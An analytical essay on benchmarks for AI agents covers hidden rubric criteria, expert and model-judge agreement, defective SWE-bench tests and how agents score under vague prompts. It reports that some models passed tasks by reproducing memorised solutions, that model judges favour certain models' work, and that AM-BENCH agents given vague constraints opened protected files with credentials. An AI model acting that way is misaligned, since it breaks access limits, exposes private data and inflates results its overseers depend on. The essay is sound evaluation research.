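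Huang and colleagues compared 24 requests with the titles of the hidden pages and found only 8 leaks in 7,385 comparisons. They also reviewed all 144 requests by hand and rated every one as worth researching. But a good research question does not imply 306 particular expectations about what a report should cover. A language model set those expectations, using links that Wikipedia's editors had made for other purposes.

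The scoring rule reduces the influence of the most distant items. The breadth score for a link is

B = 0.6x + 0.4m

where x is 1 if the report covers the link and m is the average breadth of the links below it. Where every branch has three levels, the 10 links nearest the topic determine 60% of the breadth score, about 50 links at the second level determine 24%, and about 246 at the third level determine only 16%. A separate depth score gives more credit for following a chain of links to its end, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(BD).

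Three experts rated 72 of the reports without using this formula, and their rankings of overall quality had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the benchmark's. So reports that cover more of the hidden items tend to be better, even if no reader wanted any particular item.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 57.0%. Because another Claude model had chosen the hidden items, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a model from a different company, rebuild the benchmark, and they tested four models on ten of the new cases. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 56.8% to 40.2% and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, but the four models kept their order. Ten cases is a small sample, and Kimi also rewrote the requests, so the change can't be attributed to the criteria alone. Still, a drop this large is a good reason not to read 57% as the share of a client's expectations that Claude met.

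### Should a rubric check what nobody asked for?

The best argument for implicit criteria is that many clients don't know what to ask for. Non-experts are the users in 47% of PRBench's law tasks. Someone facing a wiretapping charge can't ask for *Glik v. Cunniffe* without already knowing the law. Even an expert client pays partly for someone else to notice problems. If rubrics checked only what the request asked for, a summary of quarterly sales could score 100% without mentioning that a fifth of those sales were returned.

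An agent cannot tell which of many sensible additions the rubric's author chose. One analyst might flag the late returns in the board summary, another might compare the quarter with the same quarter last year, and a third might warn that one customer accounts for half the sales. All three additions could help a director, but the rubric in the example rewards only the first. Across many tasks, an agent whose habits resemble those of the rubric authors will score higher than an equally capable agent with different habits.

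Hidden criteria also encourage padding. If extra material isn't penalized, the safest strategy is to mention everything that might be in the rubric. All 17 criteria in PRBench's liquidity task have positive weights, so an agent loses no points by adding another page. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate correlation (about 0.24 to 0.28) between the length and score of reports from Google's and OpenAI's agents. In *LifeSearch*, the rank correlation between average report length and score across 12 systems was 0.60. The leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote about 23,700 characters per report, nearly twice as many as Claude Opus 5 in second place.

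These correlations do not prove that padding raises scores, since a longer report can also contain more of what the reader needs. In *LifeSearch*, Hy4 Preview wrote shorter reports than Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and scored higher. But a board member with ten minutes to read would notice the extra pages, and a rubric should penalize them in some way, such as with the one-page limit in the example or a negative criterion for irrelevant material.

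Implicit criteria can also accept more than one good answer. Instead of requiring the summary to mention the late returns, the rubric could require it to point out at least one matter that would change how a director reads the total. The annotators for *LifeSearch* similarly grade the comparison in a recommendation and don't insist on one choice. A criterion like this is harder to grade, because the grader has to judge whether the matter is important. It would also be too lenient if the returns were a fifth of sales, since no other observation could make up for missing them.

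The rubric's author can defend a heavy weight by pointing to the size of the returns, which is in the files. Where the files, the law or a professional standard do not settle whether a weight is justified, the benchmark's makers could give the request and files to ten professionals who have not seen the rubric and ask what they would expect in the summary. A weight of 5 has some support if nine of them mention late returns. If only one does, the criterion mostly reflects the author's preference, and a response that misses it may still have served the client well.

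## When work is marked as failing, how often is the grading standard at fault?

An agent can write a sound summary of third-quarter sales and still fail because the grader misjudges it or because the rubric requires a choice that the manager never made. Researchers can estimate how often graders misjudge work by having several experts grade the same deliverable, but to find unfair standards they have to audit the tasks themselves. OpenAI has published two such audits of software benchmarks.

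### Experts who disagree about the same deliverable

GDPval's graders compare a model's deliverable with a human professional's, without labels to show which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues record each verdict as 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They define agreement between two experts as

A = mean of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

where H₁ and H₂ are the two verdicts on the same deliverable. If both experts prefer the model's board summary, that comparison counts as 1. If one prefers it and the other calls a tie, it counts as 0.5, and if they prefer opposite sides, it counts as 0. The experts' average agreement was 70.8%. An automated grader built on GPT-5 reached 65.7% agreement with the experts.

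Guessing alone would produce a fairly high agreement rate. Two graders who flipped coins and never called a tie would agree 50% of the time. If they picked at random from all three verdicts, they would reach 5/9, or about 56%, because a tie is never more than half a point from any other verdict. Measured from 50%, the experts got about 42% of the way to perfect agreement and the automated grader about 31%. The five-point gap in their raw agreement is about a quarter of the experts' margin over coin-flipping.

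The agreement rate expected from guessing also depends on the model. GPT-4o's work won only 12.5% of the time, so two graders who ignored the deliverables and chose the human's work at random in 87.5% of cases would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the same method would give 52% agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues found higher agreement on weaker models, which they explain by how easily experts can tell those models' work from a professional's. But some of the difference would appear whenever one side nearly always wins, so an average over weak and strong models probably overstates how well experts agree about the best work.

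A simple model shows what 70.8% could mean for a single verdict. Suppose that most of the occupation would give one particular verdict on each comparison, and that each expert independently gives it with probability q. Ignoring ties,

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

so q is about 0.82. One expert would then depart from the majority view in about 18% of comparisons, and a vote of three experts would do so in about 8%. Real comparisons vary more than this, since some are obvious and others split the experts evenly. GDPval collected nine gradings per task for each model, or nearly 2,000 in total, so a model's overall score is much steadier than the verdict on any one deliverable.

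Averaging does not remove the effect of random grading errors, though, because they pull every score towards 50%. Under the same assumptions, a weak model that should win 33% of comparisons would score 39%, and a strong model that should win 87% would score 74%.

Experts can disagree about a comparison without either being wrong. Grading one took over an hour on average, so haste probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The experts considered structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and even a detailed request leaves some of these open. A treasurer who wants a one-page board summary and a finance director who wants ten pages could both grade carefully and reach opposite verdicts, so whether the agent "failed" would depend on which of them was the client. The agreement figure doesn't distinguish these cases from mistakes.

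Some experts may also have guessed which deliverable came from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues removed models' names from the files but did not change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert with strong feelings about AI tools could have favored or penalized a deliverable because of such clues.

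In the second review of a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, the experts preferred the model's work to the human's in 23% of their ratings. The second expert had no more authority than the first, so these disagreements were not necessarily grading mistakes. The sample also contained no wins, so the review did not measure how often experts would reverse a win. Out of 100 comparisons, GPT-5 would win 39 and lose 61. Reversing 23% of the losses would add 14 wins and raise its score to 53%, but reversing the same share of the wins would take away 9, leaving the score at 44%.

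The wording of the options may have kept the figure down, since choosing "model better" meant disagreeing with the original grader. About 71% of the ratings, including those of "acceptable but subpar", were for work a client could have used, so losing a comparison in GDPval often doesn't mean the model failed the job.

### Experts who check one criterion at a time

Rubrics produce much higher agreement. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) collected 80 report-writing tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each with a rubric written by a specialist. They asked two more specialists whether the response met the criterion in 1,127 pairs of a response and a criterion. Agreement was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The closest equivalent for GDPval's experts is the 42% above, or 0.42, though the two statistics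 are calculated differently.

The graders in ProfBench had an easier question to answer. One finance task concerns IFFIm, a body that sells bonds to raise money for vaccines, and one of its criteria requires the response to state that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A grader only has to check for that statement. The rubric's author has already decided the harder question of whether an investment memo could be good without it. Using a rubric therefore moves much of the disagreement from grading to writing the criteria.

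Wang and colleagues have some evidence of disagreement at that earlier stage, since reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement during drafting. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of their high standards, and the criteria could be revised before anyone graded with them. Many of the improvements may have concerned only wording. Still, a benchmark that used one specialist's first list of requirements would have contained many criteria that another specialist wanted to change.

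High agreement among graders is not evidence that a standard is fair. If a rubric requires a board summary to be a PDF and the agent submits a Word document, every grader will mark the criterion as unmet, even if the manager would have been happy with either format.

ProfBench gives its model judge the response and the criterion but not the request, because Wang and colleagues want criteria that work on their own and think the request might confuse the judge. Without the request, the judge cannot detect when a criterion goes beyond it or contradicts it.

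Model judges can also favour some models' work. To measure this, Wang and colleagues compare the judge's marks with the experts' marks on responses from three models, OpenAI's o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1. For each responding model m,

b(m) = mean of (judge's mark − expert's mark)

where each mark is 1 or 0. The bias index is the largest of the three values of b minus the smallest. A judge that is 5 points too generous to all three models has an index of 0 and leaves their ranking intact. A judge that is 6 points too generous to o3 and 1 point too generous to the others has an index of 5, and could put o3 ahead of a better model.

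When judges used more reasoning, their marks generally moved closer to the experts', but they also became more biased towards particular models' responses, mostly o3's. Wang and colleagues kept the bias index to 1 point or less in the setup they recommend. Newer models have since overtaken the 2025 judges they tested, but the index is still an easy check for any benchmark that has some human marks to compare with.

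GDPval's automated grader had a similar weakness. It agreed less with experts when grading the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with models' known tendency to prefer their own responses. Human graders also find it harder to judge between responses of similar quality, so this tendency is not the only possible cause. The automated grader also could not use the internet or run most programming languages, and it lacked some fonts, so pages could look different than on a client's computer. Patwardhan and colleagues marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable for such reasons.

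The risk of favouritism grows when a model also writes the standard. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers. The same model then earned more than 97% of the available points on each of four scales. Such a high score on open-ended research would be surprising unless the standard reflected the model's own habits, although a strong model might have led under any criteria, and Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival benchmark. Claude Opus 5's score fell after Kimi K2.6 rebuilt part of *DRBench Pro*, which also suggests favouritism.

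### Software tests that reject correct code

If a grading standard is unfair, even a grader who applies it perfectly will fail good work. This is fairly easy to study in software benchmarks, because engineers can run the tests on a correct solution and see whether it passes.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the tests, which come from the fix that the project accepted. To pass, its solution must satisfy every test of the new behaviour and all regression tests, which check that existing features still work. The issue serves as the request, and the tests as a rubric with a strict pass rule.

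Nobody wrote these issues for use in a benchmark, and many were too vague to be used in one. In 2024, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI hired professional developers to screen the tasks for appropriately scoped tests and clear issue descriptions. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the number of developers at 93. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 problems. OpenAI then released 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

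By early 2026, the best score on these 500 problems had risen to 80.9%, but progress had slowed. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They concluded that 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

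OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, and this is a minimum because nobody audited 362 of the 500 problems.

In 49 of the 82 problems (about 60%), the tests were too narrow because they required particular implementation details and rejected other code that worked. In another 26 (about 32%), the tests were too wide because they checked for functions that the issue did not mention. The remaining 7 had miscellaneous faults.

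One of the narrow cases comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that its diagram generator ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, and wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The project's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, although that name does not appear in the issue and a solution does not need to use it. A model could make the diagram show exactly what the user wanted and still fail every test in the file, because the import would stop with an error before any test ran.

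A case from SymPy, a mathematics library, shows the other fault. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds values of x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The project's fix dealt with this problem and two others, and added support for moduli that are not prime. The benchmark's description covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three problems. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero but failed on the other two problems.

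These faults favor models that have memorized the answers, because programming skill alone is not enough to meet an arbitrary hidden requirement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a new parameter called `edit_only` in the web framework Django, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, so its training data had evidently included the project's later history. OpenAI also got Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

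These figures suggest that roughly half of the leading models' failures at that time were on defective problems. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 of the 500 problems. If it solved 31 of the faulty problems, as GPT-5.2 did, and those 31 were among the 82 that OpenAI found defective, then 51 of its failures, just over half, were on defective problems. The estimate is rough because it combines results from different models, and because an attempt on a defective problem can also contain real errors. For a weaker model that fails 300 problems, the same faults could explain at most 82 failures, or 27%. As models improve, they solve the sound problems first, so defective problems make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

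### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. Its makers had people verify every task and added context to the issues so that a model could solve them. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit posted on the forum LessWrong, the new "requirements" sections describe how the project's own solution works. They often go far beyond what a model needs to pass the tests and include details that no test checks. Stating the hidden choices lets the programmer know what the tests expect, but dictating the implementation leaves the programmer less to decide.

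The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported on a second audit. An automated filter read the prompts, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks as possibly defective. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

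OpenAI sorts the faults into four categories, all of which can also occur in a rubric for the board summary.

| Fault | In software | In the board summary |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests accept only one way of writing the solution | A criterion accepts only a table headed "Net sales by territory" |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | A criterion demands a forecast for the next quarter, and nothing in the request or files suggests one |
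| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | The rubric checks the total but not the regional figures |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to behaviour that the tests reject | The manager asks for gross sales, and the criterion accepts only net sales |

OpenAI notes that "underspecified prompt" is its new name for what it called wide tests in the earlier audit. In February, the SymPy problem counted as a fault in the tests, but under the July terms it would count as a fault in the prompt. The mismatch is the same, and the benchmark's makers could fix it by mentioning the two other bugs in the issue or by deleting the tests for them. Mentioning the bugs would make the task longer and the request more specific, while deleting the tests would keep the user's original request but grade less.

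The 30% estimate includes tasks with low-coverage tests, which can pass incorrect work rather than fail correct work. Low coverage was the label engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Without those tasks, the engineers' total falls to 24.7% and the agents' to 23.3%. In both reviews, then, about a quarter of tasks can reject correct work, and most of the difference between the two totals comes from lenient tests.

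Yet a model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, and a quarter of the benchmark is more than 170. Even if every failure was on a task of this kind, the model must have passed at least 26 more of them. It may have chosen the same implementation as the original programmers by chance, or reproduced their code from its training data. OpenAI found some signs of memorised tasks in SWE-bench Pro, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that were only difficult. Counting defective tasks therefore cannot establish how many failures are undeserved, and someone has to read the failed attempts and decide whether each would have solved the user's problem.

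OpenAI develops models that these benchmarks grade, so it benefits if people blame the tests for failures. Its reports are still more useful than a general complaint, because anyone can check the Pylint tests for the function's name. Its engineers also reported low coverage more than twice as often as its agents did, even though low coverage makes models look better than they are. The two reviews overlapped on the type of fault in 74% of cases, so each category's share is less certain than the overall total.

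OpenAI traces the faults to how the tasks began. Programmers wrote the issues for colleagues, who often discussed them at length before anyone fixed the code. Programmers also wrote the tests, to check one particular fix. The benchmark keeps the issue and the tests but leaves out most of the discussion.

### Would other professionals have supplied it?

OpenAI counts a prompt as underspecified only if the missing requirement is "not reasonably inferable", so it let its agents search the project's code, where nearby functions often reveal requirements that an issue omits. In office work, earlier documents in the workspace can also reveal missing requirements.

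The panel of professionals that can help set a criterion's weight can also test whether the criterion is fair. The professionals do the job from the request and files before they see the rubric, because a requirement can look obvious to someone who already knows the answer. The benchmark's makers then check whether the professionals' work meets the criterion.

If ten engineers did the Pylint task, all of them would probably get type hints into the diagram, but few if any would name a function `get_annotation`. Requiring that name is clearly a defect, however reasonable the name was for the person who chose it.

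A majority rule would give the wrong result for the currency error in the fund reports. If only three of ten accountants noticed the error, the rule would remove the criterion, and with it the most valuable part of the task. The benchmark's makers should therefore show the criterion to the people whose work did not meet it and ask whether their own version would have served the client equally well. The seven accountants would have to admit that they missed a $25.7 million error. The engineers could run their code and show that it works. If people defend their own work out of pride, a colleague who has not done the task can make the comparison instead.

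A criterion is fair if professionals include what it requires without being prompted, or if they agree, once they see the criterion, that leaving it out was a mistake. It is defective if competent people leave out what it requires and can show that the client loses nothing.

Small panels give imprecise estimates. If seven professionals out of ten meet a criterion, the share in the whole occupation could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. But having even ten people do every task in a set the size of GDPval's 220 public tasks would take about 15,000 hours, at the average of 404 minutes per task. Asking professionals only what they would expect in the deliverable saves time, but they may forget to list things they would do automatically.

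Testing only the criteria that cause many failures takes less work. OpenAI did something similar when it began with the 138 problems that o3 could not reliably solve. This method finds standards that are too strict but misses those that are too lenient, such as software tests that accept code a project's maintainers would reject, because the work they wrongly accept is marked as passing.

### Looking for other good answers

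A criterion that most professionals agree with can still be unfair to the rest. In the board summary, eight accountants out of ten might deduct goods returned in October from third-quarter sales, while two record the returns in the fourth quarter and explain this in a note. If the firm's policy allows both, a criterion that accepts only the lower total fails two sound summaries. A majority vote would not reveal this, so someone has to ask whether a different answer would also be acceptable.

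Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeTown*, checked for faults in the grading standard as part of their review. OfficeTown simulates whole organisations in which AI "professionals" delegate work to assistants, and the benchmark drawn from it has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria. A language model drafted the criteria from the request and the source files. A second model-based review looked for errors, gaps and restrictions that the materials didn't support. Then 71 experts from eight fields examined the tasks and rubrics. They were instructed to consider valid alternative solutions and missing evidence when judging the criteria, and to look for unnecessary restrictions in the tasks.

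The experts reviewed 32,274 candidate criteria, many more than the final benchmark contains, and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, or about 12 per 100 criteria. Wei and colleagues do not separate changes that allowed another good answer from those that fixed wording or merged duplicates, so this figure is not a rate of unfair criteria. It also cannot be compared directly with ProfBench's 41.4%, because a model had already reviewed OfficeTown's criteria and ProfBench counted marks from several stages of drafting.

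Two of the tasks have rubrics that leave room for alternatives. In one, a manager at a firm called Riverbend asks for workpapers on unexplained differences in three sets of accounts. One is a $42.50 difference in the card payments. According to a memo in the files, the settlement records and fee details needed to investigate it are missing. The workpapers have to reconcile the listed differences to a total of $1,117.50, cite the records, and leave conclusions open where the evidence is lacking. Any competent accountant can calculate the total from the files. But a criterion that required the agent to book the $42.50 as a bank fee would have accepted only one plausible guess as correct.

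In the other, a design manager asks for two different concepts for a fixture, a device that holds a metal part during machining. The agent may supply either editable geometry or a program that generates it. The rubric checks whether a reader can inspect or rebuild the geometry, whether the calculations are reproducible, and whether claims about access for inspection match the design. Many different fixtures could meet these criteria. Grading them takes more work, because the grader has to examine each design instead of comparing it with a model answer.

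The review has limits that affect how far a failing mark can be trusted. The experts saw each criterion before judging it, so they could say whether it excluded a good alternative but not whether they would have thought of the criterion themselves. No expert feedback is on record for 12 of the 406 tasks. After the experts had finished, Wei and colleagues also adapted tasks and rubrics and selected criteria without further human review. GPT-5.5 then graded the agents' work, and Wei and colleagues state that the experts' review does not establish whether its marks agree with those of human graders.

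Wei and colleagues scored tasks as failures when the evaluation ended in an error, even though the work had not been judged. This happened with 14 of Claude Opus 5.5's tasks and 15 of Grok 4.7's, about 7% of Claude's failed tasks and 9% of Grok's. If Claude had passed all 14, its pass rate would have risen from 50.7% to about 54%, still below Grok's 58.4%.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate, at 74.4%. In 84 of the 404 tasks for which its results allow the comparison, it missed at least one criterion labelled critical. Wei and colleagues label a criterion critical if missing it makes the work essentially unusable. They apply the label to 3,156 of the 4,836 criteria (65%), and a model proposed some of the labels. A client might not agree that so many requirements are indispensable. Professionals could examine the critical criteria that Astra missed in those 84 tasks by first doing the work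 without the rubric and then comparing their versions with Astra's. This would cover fewer tasks than OpenAI's audit of 138 software problems, but it would give an estimate of how often the rubric rather than the agent was at fault.

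## How much do scores fall when details are removed from the prompt?

A grader can use the same rubric to score an agent's work from the fully specified request for the board summary and its work from the manager's line alone. The difference between the scores shows how much the agent depended on the missing sentences. Several research groups have made this comparison for office work, research questions and software. The drops they report range from a few points to the entire score, largely because the groups removed very different details from the prompts.

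### The same task with two requests

In a paired design, researchers give an agent each task twice, once with a full request and once with a reduced one, and grade both results against the full intended specification. Wen and colleagues write the effect as

Δ = mean of [S(a(qᵣ); q) − S(a(q); q)]

where q is the full request, qᵣ is the reduced one, a(·) is the agent's answer, and S(·; q) is the answer's score against the full request. Each task serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty between tasks do not distort the result. Benchmarks that start from a brief request, such as DAYJOB, usually have no full version to compare with.

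The weakness of the design is that part of the fall is unavoidable. Suppose the rubric for the board summary has ten equally weighted criteria, and the agent meets all ten when it has the full request. The manager's line leaves out the file format and the treatment of goods returned in October, and nothing in the folder settles either. If each has two equally sensible answers, even a perfect assistant will match the hidden specification half the time on each and meet nine criteria on average. The line also leaves out the regional table and the right source, but last quarter's summary and the note from finance supply those. An agent that ignores both documents and gets one of its two guesses right meets seven criteria. Its score falls by 30 points, of which 10 were unavoidable on average and 20 came from not reading the folder.

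In general,

F − R = (F − B) + (B − R)

where F is the agent's score with the full request, R is its score with the reduced one, and B is the score it would get if it made the best possible use of the reduced request and the files. F − B is the built-in loss. It depends on what the makers removed and says nothing about the agent's judgement, which affects only B − R.

The scoring rule can make the built-in loss much larger. Under strict pass, the perfect assistant passes only when both guesses match, which happens one time in four, so the same two open points lower its average score by 75 points instead of 10. None of the four studies below measured B, so readers have to judge the size of the built-in loss from what the researchers removed and what they left for the agent to find.

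### GDPval with shorter prompts

Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's prompts to an average of 42% of their original length in tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads). The shorter prompts left out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting expectations. Expert graders found GPT-5's work worse with these prompts than with the originals, and the model had particular trouble working out the context.

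Patwardhan and colleagues plot the win rates in a chart but do not state the size of the fall in the text. They also ran the experiment on an earlier version of the public tasks, so its win rates do not match GPT-5's 39% in the main results. The experiment is good evidence that removing details lowered scores for one model from 2025, but readers can't use it to adjust a current score.

A capable worker could have restored much of the removed detail. In the golf club's prompt, for example, a cut might remove the sentence identifying which file holds the instructions and which holds the screenshots, but a worker could find that out by opening both. If the formatting instructions were cut, however, nobody could deduce from the files that the club wants a PDF that works both in print and on screen.

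The comparison with a human may also have been uneven. The professional who produced the competing deliverable had written the task and knew its full context, and no human attempted the work from the short prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues do not state which version of the prompt the graders saw. A grader who saw only the short version would have had less reason to mark GPT-5 down for a missing format.

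### Research questions without their scope or terms

Wen and colleagues measured how removing details from prompts affects scores. Their framework, UNDERSPEC-DR, uses the three kinds of information that the junior researchers had left out of their first questions: limits of scope, precise terms, and preferences about the answer. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote questions from three benchmarks (ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench) into three versions that each left out one kind of information and a fourth that left out all three. Two of the researchers checked the rewritten questions and corrected some by hand.

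Three agents answered the questions: DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, both fairly small models trained for research, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored how well each answer covered what the complete question required. The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the complete question and for the version with all three kinds of information removed.

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
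|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 79.1 → 29.4 | 47.7 → 30.8 | 45.7 → 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 61.0 → 21.5 | 52.4 → 37.7 | 39.1 → 21.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84.0 → 33.4 | 43.8 → 20.7 | 43.1 → 25.9 |

The agents lost between 26% and 65% of their original scores when details were removed from their prompts. But the resulting questions are vaguer than most real first attempts. GPT-5.4 mini was told to "remove all the important details", whereas only 21% of the 176 pairs of real questions lacked more than one kind of information.

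Removing one kind of detail at a time is closer to what the junior researchers did. When prompts omitted the scope or used generic words in place of technical terms, average scores were roughly 14 to 23 points lower on ResearchQA and 3 to 10 points lower on the other two benchmarks. These differences are approximate because not every question had a scope or a technical term to remove. Each of these two changes produced a statistically significant fall in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, while removing preferences did so in only four. This is weak evidence that preferences matter less, because few questions stated any (27 of the 500 from ResearchQA) and small samples make real effects hard to detect.

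Individual questions show how removing details made some of this loss unavoidable. One is about the advantages and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the rewritten question left out the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood. That was a reasonable answer to the question it received, but its score fell from 83% to 42%. Another question is about the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap its prey. When "a fungus" replaced the name, the score fell from 75% to 25%. DR Tulu inferred that the question probably concerned fungi that trap nematode worms, but nothing in the question indicated which species the user was studying.

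Other omissions did not lower scores. On a question about methotrexate for "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis, the agent scored 100% with and without the quoted words because it discussed severe cases anyway. On another question, the score rose from 59% to 84% when "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced sodium hydroxide and zeolite. One such pair is weak evidence, since an agent's answers also vary for reasons unrelated to the wording.

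The accuracy of the agents' citations hardly changed. With complete questions, 50.5% of DR Tulu's cited documents supported the claims they accompanied, compared with 50.9% when all three kinds of information were missing. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 70.9% and 68.8%. Neither change was statistically significant. A reader who checks the sources would therefore find about as many bad citations as with complete questions, and could easily miss that the report answers a different question.

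An agent's score can depend on a lucky guess about the missing details, so whether it notices the gap is better evidence of judgement. Wen and colleagues sorted responses by whether they asked the user for clarification, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. When all three kinds of information were removed, the share showing no awareness ranged from 48%, for DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench, to 93%, for Tongyi DeepResearch on ResearchQA. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer.

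These rates probably overstate the problem somewhat. A person could want to know how temperature affects trapping nets in fungi generally, and an agent that answers without comment has not made a mistake. Asking for clarification can also lower the score when nobody replies. If GPT-5.4's requests for clarification on ResearchQA earned no credit, they could account for up to 11 of the 39.5 points it lost there.

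In three of the four conditions, answers that stated assumptions lost more points than answers that showed no awareness of the missing details. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may have noticed only the larger gaps, where any answer was likely to lose points, so this result does not mean that stating an assumption is harmful.

The agents also searched differently, jumping between aspects of a topic more often and narrowing their searches less. They took fewer search terms from the user's question and used more that did not come from the question, earlier searches or the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on what the models learned in training. Part of the shift occurs simply because a question with fewer specific words gives an agent fewer words to reuse. But the agents also found more new documents without making more use of them in later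 searches, though they could have learned from those documents that the question had several possible meanings.

Wen and colleagues also conclude that agents with stronger research abilities were more sensitive to missing details. This is true in points on ResearchQA, where Tongyi DeepResearch lost 50.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 39.5, mostly because Tongyi DeepResearch started with a higher score. But GPT-5.4 lost a slightly larger share of its original score (65% against 60%).

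### Removing the goal, the context or the constraints

A research question has no client files attached, so the agent has few places to look for a missing detail. The tasks in AM-BENCH include files and tools, but Huang and colleagues tried to keep the removed details from appearing in them. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the reduced versions, with instructions to check tool names, descriptions and error messages for clues, and the researchers reviewed the drafts.

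The experiment tested five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, manages its context and runs it on a task. There were 48 tasks with seven versions of each request, and each of the 20 pairings of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counts as a success if it achieves both completion and compliance. Completion means that the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliance means that it stayed within the limits on what it could open or change.

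| Version of the request | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

On average across the ambiguous and missing versions, gaps in the goal cut completion by 57.2 points and gaps in the context cut it by 51.3. Agents with unclear context also used the most tokens, about 174,000 per run compared with 107,000 for the full request, probably because they had to search through several possible sources. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0. This could be the most dangerous result for clients, because they receive finished work and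 can't tell from it that the agent opened files it should have left alone.

However, the 0% in the last row is largely due to how the researchers built the tasks. In one example, an agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer. The full request forbids it to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private information and credentials. The version without constraints removes the rule and the warnings, and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The grader still applies the original rule, so an agent that follows this instruction fails, and it can't discover that the packet contains credentials without opening it. The drafting instructions allowed similar wording in other tasks.

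The version with ambiguous constraints is a somewhat better test of caution. It tells the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of submitting the work. DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower. Both models had the same requests and hidden rules, so the built-in loss does not explain why DeepSeek V4 Flash broke the rules so much more often.

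Without its goal, the line-counting prompt contains no request, so the sensible response is to ask what the user wants. Nobody answers, and the run counts as incomplete, as it would if the agent had produced something useless. In 80.0% of runs with missing goals, the agent obeyed the constraints but did not complete the task. This figure includes runs where the agent sensibly stopped to ask and runs where it guessed wrong.

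The full requests also contained an unusual amount of help. The one for the sales report, for example, includes a sample submission with every field in place and a total filled in for each region. The two versions with weakened context omit this sample. Part of the fall in scores therefore comes from removing a template that few managers would have supplied.

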